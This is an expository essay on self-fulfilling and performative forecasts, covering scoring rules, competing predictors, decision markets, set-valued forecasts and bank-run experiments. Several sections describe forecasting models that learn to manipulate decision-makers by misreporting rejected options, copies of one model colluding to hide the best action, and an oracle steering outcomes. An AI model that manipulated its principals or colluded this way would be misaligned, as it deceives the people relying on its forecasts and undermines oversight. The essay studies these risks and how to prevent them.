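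An honest adviser reports a 70% chance of peace under A and 5% under B. The government takes A, and the adviser's expected score is 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the adviser instead reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the government takes B. The forecast for B is accurate and B's outcome is easy to predict, so the expected score is 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.905. The adviser gains 0.325 points, and the chance of peace falls by 65 percentage points.

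This would not show up in the adviser's record, because every false forecast concerns an action the government never took. Over a hundred such crises, about five would end in peace, as forecast, although seventy could have.

The adviser has this incentive whenever the worse action has the more predictable outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an action's outcome is more predictable the further its chance of peace is from 50%. If B leads to peace 5% of the time, the adviser would expect a higher score from honesty only if A led to peace more than 95% of the time.

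*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example in which a patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor rewarded for accuracy scores best by forecasting a 90% chance of death without the extra care and an even higher chance with it, so that the doctors withhold the care. This danger arises only if the predictor chooses its forecasts to improve its score, and Hudson lists several ways training might produce such a predictor.

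Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the quadratic rule is not to blame. Their result concerns a single adviser and a reader who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast. It also concerns *symmetric* scoring rules, which ignore the labels on actions and outcomes and so treat a forecast of war exactly like an equally accurate forecast of peace. No symmetric rule can guarantee all of the following:

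- The adviser does strictly best by being honest about the action that the reader takes.
- The adviser never gains by lying about the other actions.
- The reader ends up taking the action that is really best.

### Rewarding the outcome itself

A government can avoid this result by making the adviser's score asymmetric. If it adds a bonus for peace, honesty earns a higher score in the example once the bonus exceeds half a point. A bonus of two points works for any pair of probabilities, because an honest forecast that peace has probability p then has an expected score of 1 + 2p², which rises with p. With that bonus, the adviser would expect 1.98 points from A and 1.005 from B.

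Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a purer form of this idea in 2020, in which the adviser's reward is simply how well things turn out for the reader. This rewards the adviser for helping the reader choose well, but its forecasts may be meaningless. Forecasts of 20% for A and 10% for B would receive the same reward as accurate ones if they led to the same choice. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij address this by adding an accuracy score, too small for the adviser to gain by leading the reader to a worse action. The government must know in advance the smallest difference in value between any two of its options to set the size of this score.

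Hudson objects that the reader must put a value on every outcome. To reward peace, for example, a government would have to weigh a bad treaty against a short war and write the answer into a formula. The bonus also gives the adviser a stake in events. A government might welcome an adviser rewarded for peace, but it could hardly defend one that received a larger bonus when a particular party won an election.

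### Choosing at random

Another way to avoid the problem is for the government to occasionally act against the forecasts. The idea comes from research on *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In a decision market, the decision-maker opens one betting market for each possible action, takes the action whose market predicts the best outcome, and cancels all bets on the others.

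Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how a trader could exploit a market used to choose between actions. A manager wants to hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives the weaker developer a 60% chance and the stronger one 80%. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%, and so can profit only by correcting the weaker developer's price, and only if that developer is hired. The trader therefore raises that price to 70% and bets against the stronger developer until the stronger developer's price falls below 70%. The manager hires the weaker developer, the bets against the stronger one are cancelled, and the trader expects to profit from the correction. Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule makes every trader honest in a market whose owner always takes the action that looks best.

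The remedy that Chen and her colleagues propose has two parts. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the probability of the action that came up. Suppose the government takes the favoured action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest adviser's expected score is

0.99 × (0.58 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.905 / 0.01) = 1.485.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total whichever action the government favours and gains nothing by changing the choice. Lying about A now lowers the expected total, because the government sometimes tries A. A forecast of 0% for A has an expected quadratic score of −0.40, which reduces the total to 0.505.

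Chen and colleagues also prove that a strict incentive for honesty about every action requires each action to have some chance of being chosen, however small. If the list of military options includes a nuclear strike, the government must be prepared to launch one at random. Reducing the chance does not solve the problem, because the score for an unlikely action is multiplied by a correspondingly larger number, so the possible payments grow without limit.

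Few governments could accept even the milder case. In one crisis in a hundred, the government would take the action with a 5% chance of peace, and a minister would have to explain that a random number had ruled out the one with a 70% chance. If the adviser expected the minister to overrule the lottery, its reason to hide A would return. Chen and her colleagues raise this doubt about their own scheme, calling a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer "simply not credible behavior". Randomness is easier to accept in software that makes the same low-stakes choice many times. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning programs that pool their information under such scores.

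### Scoring repeated cases

The adviser prefers B because the quadratic score's penalty for unpredictability is 0.42 for A and 0.095 for B. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest estimating that penalty and removing it, so that the adviser is penalized only for inaccuracy. This requires at least two comparable cases for each action the government takes.

With two cases and a forecast of p for both, their formula gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens twice, p² if it never happens and p² − p if it happens once. The last is negative, so it is a small reward. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)², the squared inaccuracy of the forecast. An honest adviser therefore expects a penalty of zero under either A or B and has no reason to hide A. But it also has no positive reason to be honest about A, since a government that takes B still learns nothing about what would have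 happened under A.

The method also works when the reader doesn't simply choose the action that looks best, which is useful because Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove that ordinary scores can then reward misreporting even about the action taken. In Boeken's illustration, an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under the other. Honest forecasts lead the reader to take the first action, while reporting 40% for both leads the reader to take the second and earns the forecaster a better score. But pairs of comparable cases are much easier to find among loan applicants than among wars, and a ministry may never face two similar currency crises.

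### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's proposal removes the penalty for unpredictability without needing repeated cases. The government asks two predictors for conditional forecasts, and each one's final score is its own score minus the other's. The competition is *zero-sum*, because whatever one gains the other loses. If their forecasts for the chosen action are p₁ and p₂ and the true chance is q, the first predictor's expected score is

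2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)².

The unpredictability penalty is the same for both predictors, so it cancels out. Neither can gain from a more predictable world, because its rival would gain equally.

The government believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then takes the action that looks best. In the table, both predictors report the true 5% for B, and only their forecasts for A vary.

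| First predictor's forecast for A | Second predictor's forecast for A | Action taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 70% | A | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 70% | A | −0.18 | 0.18 |

If both predictors call A hopeless, either can gain 0.98 points by telling the truth, because the government then takes A and the outcome shows how poor the other's forecast was. Exaggerating the chance of peace under B also fails. A predictor that claimed a 90% chance would get B chosen, and a rival that had said 5% would expect to win by 1.445 points.

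Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors and concerns *equilibria*, situations in which no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. It is an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest, and in every equilibrium the reader takes the action that is actually best. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can work for readers with any consistent preferences. He concludes that this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so someone has to build it in.

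The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and cares only about its own score, that the predictors reach an equilibrium, and that the reader keeps to the stated way of choosing. With two predictors, a reader who can rank gambles consistently may average the forecasts instead, which is probably easier for a government than ignoring the more pessimistic adviser.

The guarantee is also weaker for actions that the government rejects. A predictor has no incentive to lie about them, but it usually has no incentive to be accurate either. A ministry that needed to show parliament why it had rejected an option could not rely on the forecast for that option. Hudson proposes choosing with a little randomness, but only among actions that the ministry would be willing to risk if it knew the truth. This gives the predictor a reason to be honest about those actions, while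 the probability of choosing the nuclear strike can stay at zero.

### Experiments with joint scoring

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson deliberately let training reward each forecasting network for influencing that choice, which ordinary training on historical records would not do.

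Networks trained this way without competition learned to manipulate the decision-maker towards predictable actions, which made them the most accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and around then the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

Hudson set up the competition in two ways. In one, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of a single network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. Under both methods, accuracy kept rising for both chosen and unchosen actions, and the decision-maker was significantly better off than without competition.

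Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between the two slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation further and faster than ending the reward for influence. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as ending the reward. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen. The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used a different scoring rule, added competitors or first trained the networks on historical data.

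These experiments are good evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts when most of the theory's conditions are met. The competitors came from the same network, the list of actions was complete, and only the decision-maker read the forecasts. An adviser to a government could not count on any of these conditions.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Predictors that only maximize their scores have little to gain from colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that cooperation can even help. When a reader averages the forecasts of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may be unable to correct the average alone. If the honest predictors can act together, they can get the best action chosen and gain points at the dishonest predictor's expense.

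The protection disappears if the predictors have goals besides scoring points. Suppose a government uses two copies of the same model, and both have a goal that action B would advance. Both can report 0% for A without losing points, since each still scores zero. One copy could gain 0.98 points by giving a different forecast, but the other would lose the same amount, so copies that try to maximize their combined score have no reason to do this. A government that wants real competition would therefore need predictors with different origins, and even then it could not easily tell whether they shared a goal.

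Honest predictors can also make the same mistake. If both learned from the same records and wrongly give A a 3% chance of bringing peace, the government takes B and each scores zero, because the competition rewards a predictor only for being less wrong than its rival. The error can last indefinitely, since nobody ever tries A. Chen's lottery would eventually expose it, but the government would sometimes have to take the action that everybody thinks is worse.

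Another problem arises when the predictors make different mistakes. If one predictor honestly but wrongly gives B a 75% chance, a government that believes the more favourable forecast will choose B over A. Averaging the forecasts would help, because B would get 40% and A would keep its 70%. Hudson argues that small errors still lead to a choice close to the best under either method. Large errors are more dangerous when the list of actions is long, because the most favourable of many forecasts is likely to be an overestimate.

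### Actions nobody listed

A conditional forecast can't be more precise than its description of the action. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. By predicting a poor meal, the forecaster might persuade the diner to order something cheap, making the prediction come true. A forecast about "sanctions" has the same problem, because the word might mean a travel ban on ten officials or an oil embargo, and a pessimistic forecast could affect which one the ministry adopts.

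Describing each action in detail solves this but makes the list much longer. Hudson shows how to search the list quickly by splitting it in half, asking how things would turn out if the final choice came from each half, and repeating this with the half that has the better forecast. A ministry with a thousand possible sanctions packages would need about ten comparisons. Hudson also proves that the search keeps the incentive for honesty.

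Searching a list of actions cannot find one that is missing from it. If a quiet offer of talks would bring peace 90% of the time but nobody had thought of it, the forecasts of 70% and 5% would both be correct and the government would still choose badly. Adding "anything else" to the list does not help much, because the forecast for that entry depends on what the government would think of doing, which the forecast itself may influence.

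### When other people read the forecast

The hardest case for this view is a forecast that reaches people whose actions the question does not mention. Suppose the ministry publishes its forecasts for the bank. With a guarantee, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 3% whatever anybody announces. Without a guarantee, depositors respond to the published number according to the bank-run formula. Publishing "If there is no guarantee, the chance of a run is 10%" would then make the statement true, but so would publishing it with 60% or 90% in place of 10%.

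If the ministry would pay for a guarantee only when the risk without one exceeded 50%, the adviser's choice between forecasting 10% and 90% would decide whether taxpayers guaranteed the bank. Competition between predictors would not determine which forecast the ministry received, because Hudson's theorem assumes that the true chance under each action is fixed. If both predictors said 90% and depositors believed the more alarming forecast, a predictor that switched to 10% would lose points. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij acknowledge that their condition, that a forecast affects the outcome only through the named actions, may be hard to justify in practice.

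Secrecy would restore the condition only if the forecast never leaked and depositors learned nothing from what the ministry did. Alternatively, the ministry could specify the depositors' behaviour as well, for example by asking how likely the bank is to fail if the ministry gives no guarantee and depositors withdraw a tenth of their money. The answer could be correct no matter who read it. But the ministry cannot choose how much depositors withdraw, so it would still need a forecast of withdrawals before deciding whether to give the guarantee, and publishing that forecast could change how much they withdraw.

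## The view that influence is acceptable if a public rule picks the forecast

The ministry cannot publish a forecast for a bank without affecting the depositors who read it. A fifth view accepts this influence, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. It holds that a rule people can read in advance should determine the choice between honest answers such as 10% and 90%.

Supporters of a public rule can disagree about whether it should take a forecast's consequences into account. Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves them out and produces a range of probabilities. Several philosophers of science think that a forecast's effects can count in its favour, which would allow a rule that picks whichever possible forecast would have the best results.

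### Why a single number forces a choice

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the start-up receives. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true, though 80% only precariously. The founder's question gives the oracle no reason to prefer one of these numbers, so something else must determine which one it gives. Heitzig worries that a capable system could steer that choice towards outcomes it favours.

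His solution is a *set-valued forecast*, which gives a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. The obvious requirement, that the set contain the true chance after people have read the forecast, is too weak. A set containing only 10% meets it, as does a set containing only 90%, and because these sets have no number in common, there is no single smallest set for a rule to select. The range from 0% to 100% also meets the requirement but gives the founder no information.

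The requirement also does not account for how readers use a range. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" may plan for 40% to be safe, or for 10% out of optimism. The forecast gives them no reason to avoid either choice, so it should remain correct whichever number they plan for.

### The smallest set that survives every reading

Heitzig therefore calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader adopting some part of it and acting on that part. If f(C) is the true chance after the reader acts on the set C, the condition is

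C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ ⊆ C means that C′ is a part of C, possibly the whole. No way of using such a forecast can make it wrong, and it includes no probability that could not come about. The parts include the empty set, which stands for a reader who acts as if the oracle had refused to answer. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore contain the baseline, which is the chance of the event when there is no forecast.

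More than one set may satisfy the condition. Heitzig's rule is to report the smallest, which the system can build up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Add the baseline.
3. Work out the true chance if the reader acted on each part of the set so far, and add the results.
4. Repeat the third step until it produces nothing new. If the numbers keep approaching a value without reaching it, add that value too.

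This procedure reaches the answer if small changes in the set produce only small changes in the reader's response. Otherwise, the system may have to continue the procedure from the limit.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem shows that a smallest set exists. It applies to functions on a complete lattice, which here means a collection of sets in which any group of members has a smallest member containing them all and a largest member contained in them all. If enlarging the input never removes anything from the output, the function has a smallest fixed point. Heitzig's function takes a set and returns all the probabilities that its parts could produce. A larger set contains every part of a smaller one, so the function meets this condition.

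Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this theorem guarantees that an answer exists without requiring continuity, and it identifies a specific answer. Once the system has estimated how people would respond to each possible report, it has no further choices to make.

However, the answer may be useless, as it is for the ministry that releases emergency grain only when the forecast chance of famine reaches 50%. Without a forecast, famine is certain, so the set must contain 100%. If the ministry acts on 100%, it releases the grain and there is no famine, so the set must also contain 0%. The answer, reported as a range, is "0% to 100%". The rule works even where no single number would stay accurate once published, but here the ministry learns nothing about the harvest.

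### Ranges for the bank run

Heitzig also proves a simpler result for answers that must be unbroken ranges. It holds if the reaction function is continuous, raising the forecast never lowers the true chance, and people who hear a range respond no more extremely than they would to some single number within it. The answer is then the range from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction of the baseline would reach.

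Suppose the bank has a 40% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The range must include 40%, because a reader may ignore the forecast. It must also include 35.5%, the true chance if depositors act on a forecast of 40%, and 30.4%, the true chance if they act on 35.5%. Repeating this step gives numbers that fall towards 10%, so the range must extend that far. The newspaper can stop there and print "10% to 40%", because every forecast in that range leads to a true chance between 10% and 35.5%.

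| Chance of a run with no forecast | Where repeated correction leads | Range under Heitzig's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% to 40% |
| 59% | 10% | 10% to 59% |
| 61% | 90% | 61% to 90% |
| 65% | 90% | 65% to 90% |

(The bank-run curve slopes very slightly downwards for forecasts below 1%, but these play no part in the table.)

The 60% threshold is still a problem because the ranges for baselines of 59% and 61% do not overlap. At a baseline of exactly 60%, the range would shrink to the single number 60%, so the forecast would look most precise when the situation is least stable.

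The rule also gives a needlessly wide range when readers work against the forecast, as the garrison does. The simple result does not cover a downward-sloping reaction function, but the same steps give the garrison a range of 32% to 80% if the commander responds no more extremely to a range than to a number within it. A self-consistent forecaster could have given 50%, the only number that stays accurate after the commander responds to it.

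### The start-up and the even-handed range

The start-up example shows that the smallest answer can leave out good outcomes. Heitzig gives the company a 40% baseline and assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder, which pulls the chance of success back towards 40%. One of the three self-consistent forecasts, 80%, is an unstable threshold, like the 60% in the bank run.

His rule gives the numbers from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated points up to 40%. The isolated points appear because the founder's response to ambiguity violates the assumption about how people react to ranges. More importantly, the rule leaves out the optimistic forecasts of 80% and 90%, because the baseline lies below the threshold and the procedure therefore moves down towards 10%.

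Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version of the rule, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single number. For the start-up, that set is the whole range from 10% to 90%. For the bank run, it is also 10% to 90% for all four baselines in the table. This removes the sensitivity near 60%, but also most of the information.

He leaves open which version is better. The oracle chooses nothing under either version, but whoever writes the rule must decide whether a founder should hear about futures she would not reach from her current situation.

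### What a minister can do with a range

A range may be enough for a decision that depends on a threshold. If a ministry would guarantee a bank's deposits only when the chance of a run exceeded 50%, it would withhold the guarantee at a forecast of 10% to 40% and give it at 65% to 90%. If the threshold were 20%, a forecast of 10% to 40% would not show whether the chance exceeded it, though a cautious ministry could act on the upper end and pay for the guarantee. A forecast of 10% to 90% would help almost no ministry decide.

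The minister could also choose a number from the range. Strong self-consistency allows the minister to announce 10%, and under the bank-run formula depositors would then make that forecast true. The minister would still be steering the outcome, but the minister answers to parliament. The best practical argument for reporting a range may be that it moves the choice from the adviser to the minister.

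The minister loses that control if the range itself becomes public. One newspaper might report a risk "as low as 10%" and another a risk of "up to 40%". The true chance would still be within the range, but editors would have influenced where it fell.

Reporting a range can also mean withholding a more precise estimate. In Heitzig's model, the start-up's chance of success is about 41% after the founder hears "10% to 90%". The oracle needs such estimates to construct its answer but gives the founder only the range. Telling her 41% would not help, because she would react to that number and her chance of success would fall to about 32%.

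Heitzig's preprint, which he produced with the help of an AI assistant, consists of proofs and invented examples. It contains no test of how people respond to ranges, although the rule depends on the oracle predicting those responses.

### When a true forecast is a bad one

Heitzig's rule does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. If the chance of a run were 65% without a forecast, the newspaper would print "65% to 90%", even though a forecast of 10% would also have come true. Anyone who thinks this is a bad result already accepts that a forecast can be faulty even if it comes true.

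King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. Neither knows that a software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more crime there, so the forecasts appear to work. Captain Rotation keeps the number of officers in each area the same and uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult shifts. At the end of the month, she sees that the forecasts do not match the recorded crime and starts looking for the fault.

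Captain Deployment has made what King and Mertens call a *process mistake*, treating something as independent of one's own actions when those actions affect it. Such mistakes also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If they are asked to justify the rise in recorded crime, the forecaster can sincerely reply that forecasters only predict, and the captain can sincerely reply that she only relied on the prediction.

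A range can hide an error in the same way. Suppose a bank's true baseline is 40%, but the system estimates it at 65%. The newspaper prints "65% to 90%", and whichever number in that range depositors act on, the true chance of a run ends up between 66% and 90%. Across a hundred such banks, at least 66 or so would probably suffer runs, compared with about 40 if the newspaper had printed nothing. The outcomes would match the forecasts, so nobody would learn that the baseline estimate was wrong. Heitzig's rule removes the system's freedom to choose among answers, but the answers still depend on the system's estimates.

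### When accuracy leads to disaster

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows how a forecaster optimized only for accuracy can make everyone worse off. In its model, members of a group decide whether to cooperate by giving something up to prevent a shared loss, as people do when they limit their contacts in a pandemic. Everyone is safe if enough members cooperate; otherwise, each risks losing what they have. A forecaster announces who will cooperate, and people who trust the forecast cooperate only if it implies that the group would be exactly one person short without them.

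Suppose that a group of ten needs five cooperators. The first forecast determines what happens:

- If it names exactly five cooperators, each of the five expects four others to cooperate and so joins in. The remaining five expect enough people without them. The forecast comes true and the group is safe.
- If it names seven, everyone thinks that the group can manage without them, and nobody cooperates.
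- If it names three, everyone thinks that the effort will fail even with their help, and nobody cooperates.
- If it names four, the other six each think that they are the missing fifth person, so six people cooperate. The forecaster corrects its next forecast to six, and then nobody cooperates.

Once nobody cooperates, the forecaster predicts that nobody will, and it is always right. Góis and colleagues prove that if N people all know the whole forecast and trust it fully, repeated retraining from a random starting forecast reaches a stable result within two steps. The probability that nobody cooperates in that result is at least 1 minus a quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so in a large group accuracy almost always leads to the bad outcome.

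A forecast of exactly five cooperators is just as accurate as a forecast of none, so a forecaster could choose it for its results without saying anything false. But in a chain of three people who each need help from their neighbours, Góis and colleagues find that the only forecast that comes true is that nobody cooperates. A forecaster could therefore bring about full cooperation there only by announcing something false.

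They also simulated a network of 20 people who lost trust in the forecaster when it was wrong. A predictor trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation, except when the group needed only a small share of cooperators. A predictor trained for the group's welfare did better but was less accurate, and it had to stay accurate enough for people to keep listening. This predictor could calculate exactly how each person would respond, which a government adviser could not do, and real people do not follow the model's rule so strictly. The work is good evidence that accuracy is not a neutral aim, but it provides little evidence of how often accuracy and welfare conflict in practice.

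### Pandemic models that hope to be wrong

The best-documented case of a forecast intended to change its outcome comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model whose main graph showed projected demand for critical-care beds in Britain far exceeding supply, even with the existing plan to slow the epidemic. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the model's influence through three channels.

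The graph in the Imperial paper may have contributed to a change in the scientific advice given to ministers. The government's scientific advisory group had been offering them a choice of measures, but two days after discussing the paper on 16 March, it made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately. The paper's effect on policy is clearer, because the government drastically changed its strategy on 16 March and adopted almost all of the Imperial team's measures within days. A direct effect on the public is more speculative, though people in many places reduced their contacts before any rule required it.

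Deaths then stayed below the level projected without new measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the projection assumed nobody would adopt those measures, so the lower figure did not refute it. The modellers had hoped for a change of course. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that a model can succeed by altering an epidemic as well as by predicting one. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, goes further, arguing that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model, so people can judge the model by whether it achieved that purpose.

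In *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, Northcott (2022) is more critical and argues that this kind of modelling fails because it assumes stability. He prefers less ambitious work, such as the Imperial team's later estimate of how easily the Alpha variant spread.

Even if the defence succeeds, it supports choosing forecasts for their effects only to a limited extent. The Imperial team published what it believed would happen if the government kept to its existing plan. It chose which scenarios to show and how vividly to show them. That is very different from announcing a 10% risk for a bank because that number calms depositors.

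### When the forecaster becomes a policymaker

The philosophers Winsberg and Harvard reject the whole approach. According to Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025), they consider it unjust and deceitful for scientists to use a model to bring about the outcomes they want, because the public thinks it is following the science when it is following the scientists' values. They call the practice "a serious threat to democratic decision making".

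Ortmann agrees that this is a serious worry but rejects the conclusion that such use is never legitimate. He returns to van Basshuysen and colleagues' comparison with a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. The doctor wants the warning to change the patient's behaviour and cannot say how long the patient will live, but nobody accuses the doctor of deceit. Ortmann concludes that influencing people through forecasts need not be paternalistic. Where a paternalistic choice is unavoidable, he thinks it must be possible to justify one of the options.

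The newspaper's choice between 10% and 90% is a case of this kind, since any honest number it prints will influence what happens to the bank. But the comparison with the doctor works less well for a government's adviser. The patient went to the doctor for help and wants to stay healthy. Depositors have not asked the ministry to manage their expectations, and some would prefer an early warning so they could withdraw their money before others did.

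The scale is different too. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen observes that a prediction of a bank failure has little power if few people hear it and fewer believe it. A central bank's forecast would reach almost everyone with money at stake, and most of them would take it seriously.

That power could disappear if people learned how the forecaster chose its numbers. If a newspaper printed 10% for every bank, sound or not, depositors would learn nothing about their own. If they stopped paying attention, the chance of a run at the bank in the example would return to 40%. King and Mertens make the related point that a forecast made in order to bring about its outcome works only while someone is unaware of that purpose. Once everyone understands that this is its only purpose, the forecast has become an instruction or a plan.

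An honest forecaster can still lose people's trust. In the autumn of 2020, the British government's scientific advisers called for a short lockdown with increasing urgency, but ministers refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over the earlier Imperial projections may have contributed to the refusal.

Khosrowi (2023), in *Managing Performative Models*, finds neither the appraisal view nor the mitigation view fully compelling. The appraisal view gives a model credit for its good effects, which raises severe concerns about whose moral values determine which effects are good. Góis and colleagues add that the mitigation view, which corrects forecasts for people's responses, may also reflect moral values, and it leads to the worst outcome in their model. Forecasters therefore cannot avoid moral choices by focusing on accuracy, but this does not entitle them to make those choices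 for everyone else.

### Written criteria and who should write them

LawZero's Scientist AI tries to separate these roles by leaving the choice of forecast to the Scaffold, the program code around its Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to take predicted consequences into account only through "explicit, audited criteria". When several forecasts would each hold once announced, Heitzig reports, the criteria they suggest include:

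- a measure of calibration;
- how close the candidate comes to satisfying f(p) = p;
- a preference for the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

In the bank-run example, all three honest forecasts perfectly satisfy the two technical criteria, so those criteria give no reason to choose one over another. The rule picks 10% only because it also favours less harm, and someone has decided that a run is the harm to avoid. That decision is easy to defend for banks, but in an election there is no agreed harm to minimise.

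Heitzig proposes his own rule for such cases because it gives the same answer whichever outcome people prefer. If the question were about the chance of no run instead of a run, the range of 10% to 40% would become 60% to 90%. In his version of the design, a network estimates the true chance after each possible report, and a separate program searches for the smallest strongly self-consistent set. The network can then be trained on accuracy alone, provided that no training signal depends on which report the search selected. The Scaffold would need some adjustment because Bengio and colleagues designed it to release a single output rather than a set.

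A written rule at least gives people something to question. If a bank run followed a forecast of "65% to 90%", a parliamentary committee could ask who chose the rule and why, which it could not do if the preference were hidden in the adviser's training. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, ask for more than a published rule. They discuss software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and that may itself make reoffending more likely. They want its developers and users to explain how it interacts with the institutions around it. By that standard, a ministry issuing a bank forecast would have to publish its estimate of how depositors react, as well as the rule for choosing the number.

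It is less clear who should write the criteria. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that such systems create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers, which leaves open how to divide the work. A developer understands the system best but has no mandate to decide how much risk depositors should bear. A finance ministry has more of a mandate, but it benefits from forecasts that make its policies look successful. A legislature could set general rules for each kind of question, for example by allowing the Scaffold to prefer fewer bank runs but forbidding it to consider who wins an election. A regulator could then check that the code followed those rules.

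Whoever writes the rule would have to do so before seeing the estimates. For a bank with a 65% baseline, the least-harm rule gives 10%, Heitzig's smallest range is 65% to 90%, and his even-handed range is 10% to 90%. An official who knew the baseline and could still change the rule could pick any of these forecasts and present it as the result of a neutral procedure.

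## How far forecasts have moved banks and markets

The five views disagree most where readers amplify a forecast, as the newspaper's depositors did near 60%. If real depositors and traders never react that strongly, each question has only one honest answer, and nobody has to decide who should choose among several. Economists have a standard theory of why people might react that strongly and laboratory evidence that they sometimes do, but the cause of a real crisis is much harder to establish.

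### Why a sound bank can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. In the model, a bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money in projects that pay well only if left to finish. Depositors value this arrangement because they don't know when they will need cash, but the bank cannot repay everyone at once, even if all its investments are good.

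In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) simplified the model for use in a laboratory. In a small example of their version, ten people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank promises $154 to anyone who withdraws early, an unrealistically generous sum that makes the effect easy to see. The remaining money then doubles, and the people who waited share it equally. If the bank cannot pay everyone who withdraws early, they divide what it has. Nobody in this version needs cash early, so people withdraw only because they expect others to.

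| People who withdraw early | Each of them receives | Each person who waits receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $200 |
| 1 | $154 | $188 |
| 3 | $154 | $154 |
| 5 | $154 | $92 |
| 7 | $143 | $0 |
| 10 | $100 | – |

A depositor who expects the other nine to wait should also wait, and get $200 rather than the $154 from withdrawing. If the depositor expects the other nine to withdraw, joining them would bring $100 and waiting would bring nothing. Either expectation comes true if everyone holds it. The bank's investments are equally good in both cases, but a run leaves each depositor with $100 instead of $200.

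Deposit insurance removes the bad outcome. If the government guarantees $200 to everyone who waits, waiting pays better whatever the others do, so nobody runs and the guarantee costs the government nothing. A smaller guarantee may not be enough. If it covered only the original $100, a depositor who expected six others to withdraw could still get $143 by joining them. Insurance also gives depositors less reason to avoid reckless banks, which the example leaves out.

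The model doesn't determine which outcome an uninsured bank will reach. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that the outcome might depend on a *sunspot*, economists' term for something everyone can see but that has no bearing on the bank's health. A published forecast could act as a sunspot even if it contained no information.

### Random forecasts in the laboratory

Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, first ran the game without any forecast. The result depended on how many depositors needed to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. Groups settled on waiting when only a few were needed, and on a run when nearly everyone was. In between, the results varied widely from group to group.

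Arifovic and Jiang then added a randomly generated forecast. Groups of ten played 50 rounds, after six practice rounds, and saw on screen what each choice would pay. Every round began with one of two public messages. For the bank in the table, the calm message would be that three or fewer people would withdraw, and the alarming message that three or more would. Players read in the instructions that the messages were random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen. Each message had an 80% chance of being repeated in the next round, to avoid constant switching.

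They ran six sessions with each of three banks.

| Share of depositors who must wait before waiting pays | Extra withdrawals after the alarming message, out of ten | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | Nearly everyone waited, whatever the message |
| 70% | 5.09 | Four groups followed the message throughout, and two ended in a permanent run |
| 90% | 0.69 | Nearly everyone eventually withdrew, whatever the message |

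In the four groups that followed the message, withdrawals averaged between 0.36 and 2.14 after the calm forecast and between 7.79 and 8.54 after the alarming one. The bank never ran out of money after a calm forecast, but it ran out in 71% to 86% of the rounds that began with an alarming one. Both forecasts usually came true, although neither contained any information about the bank.

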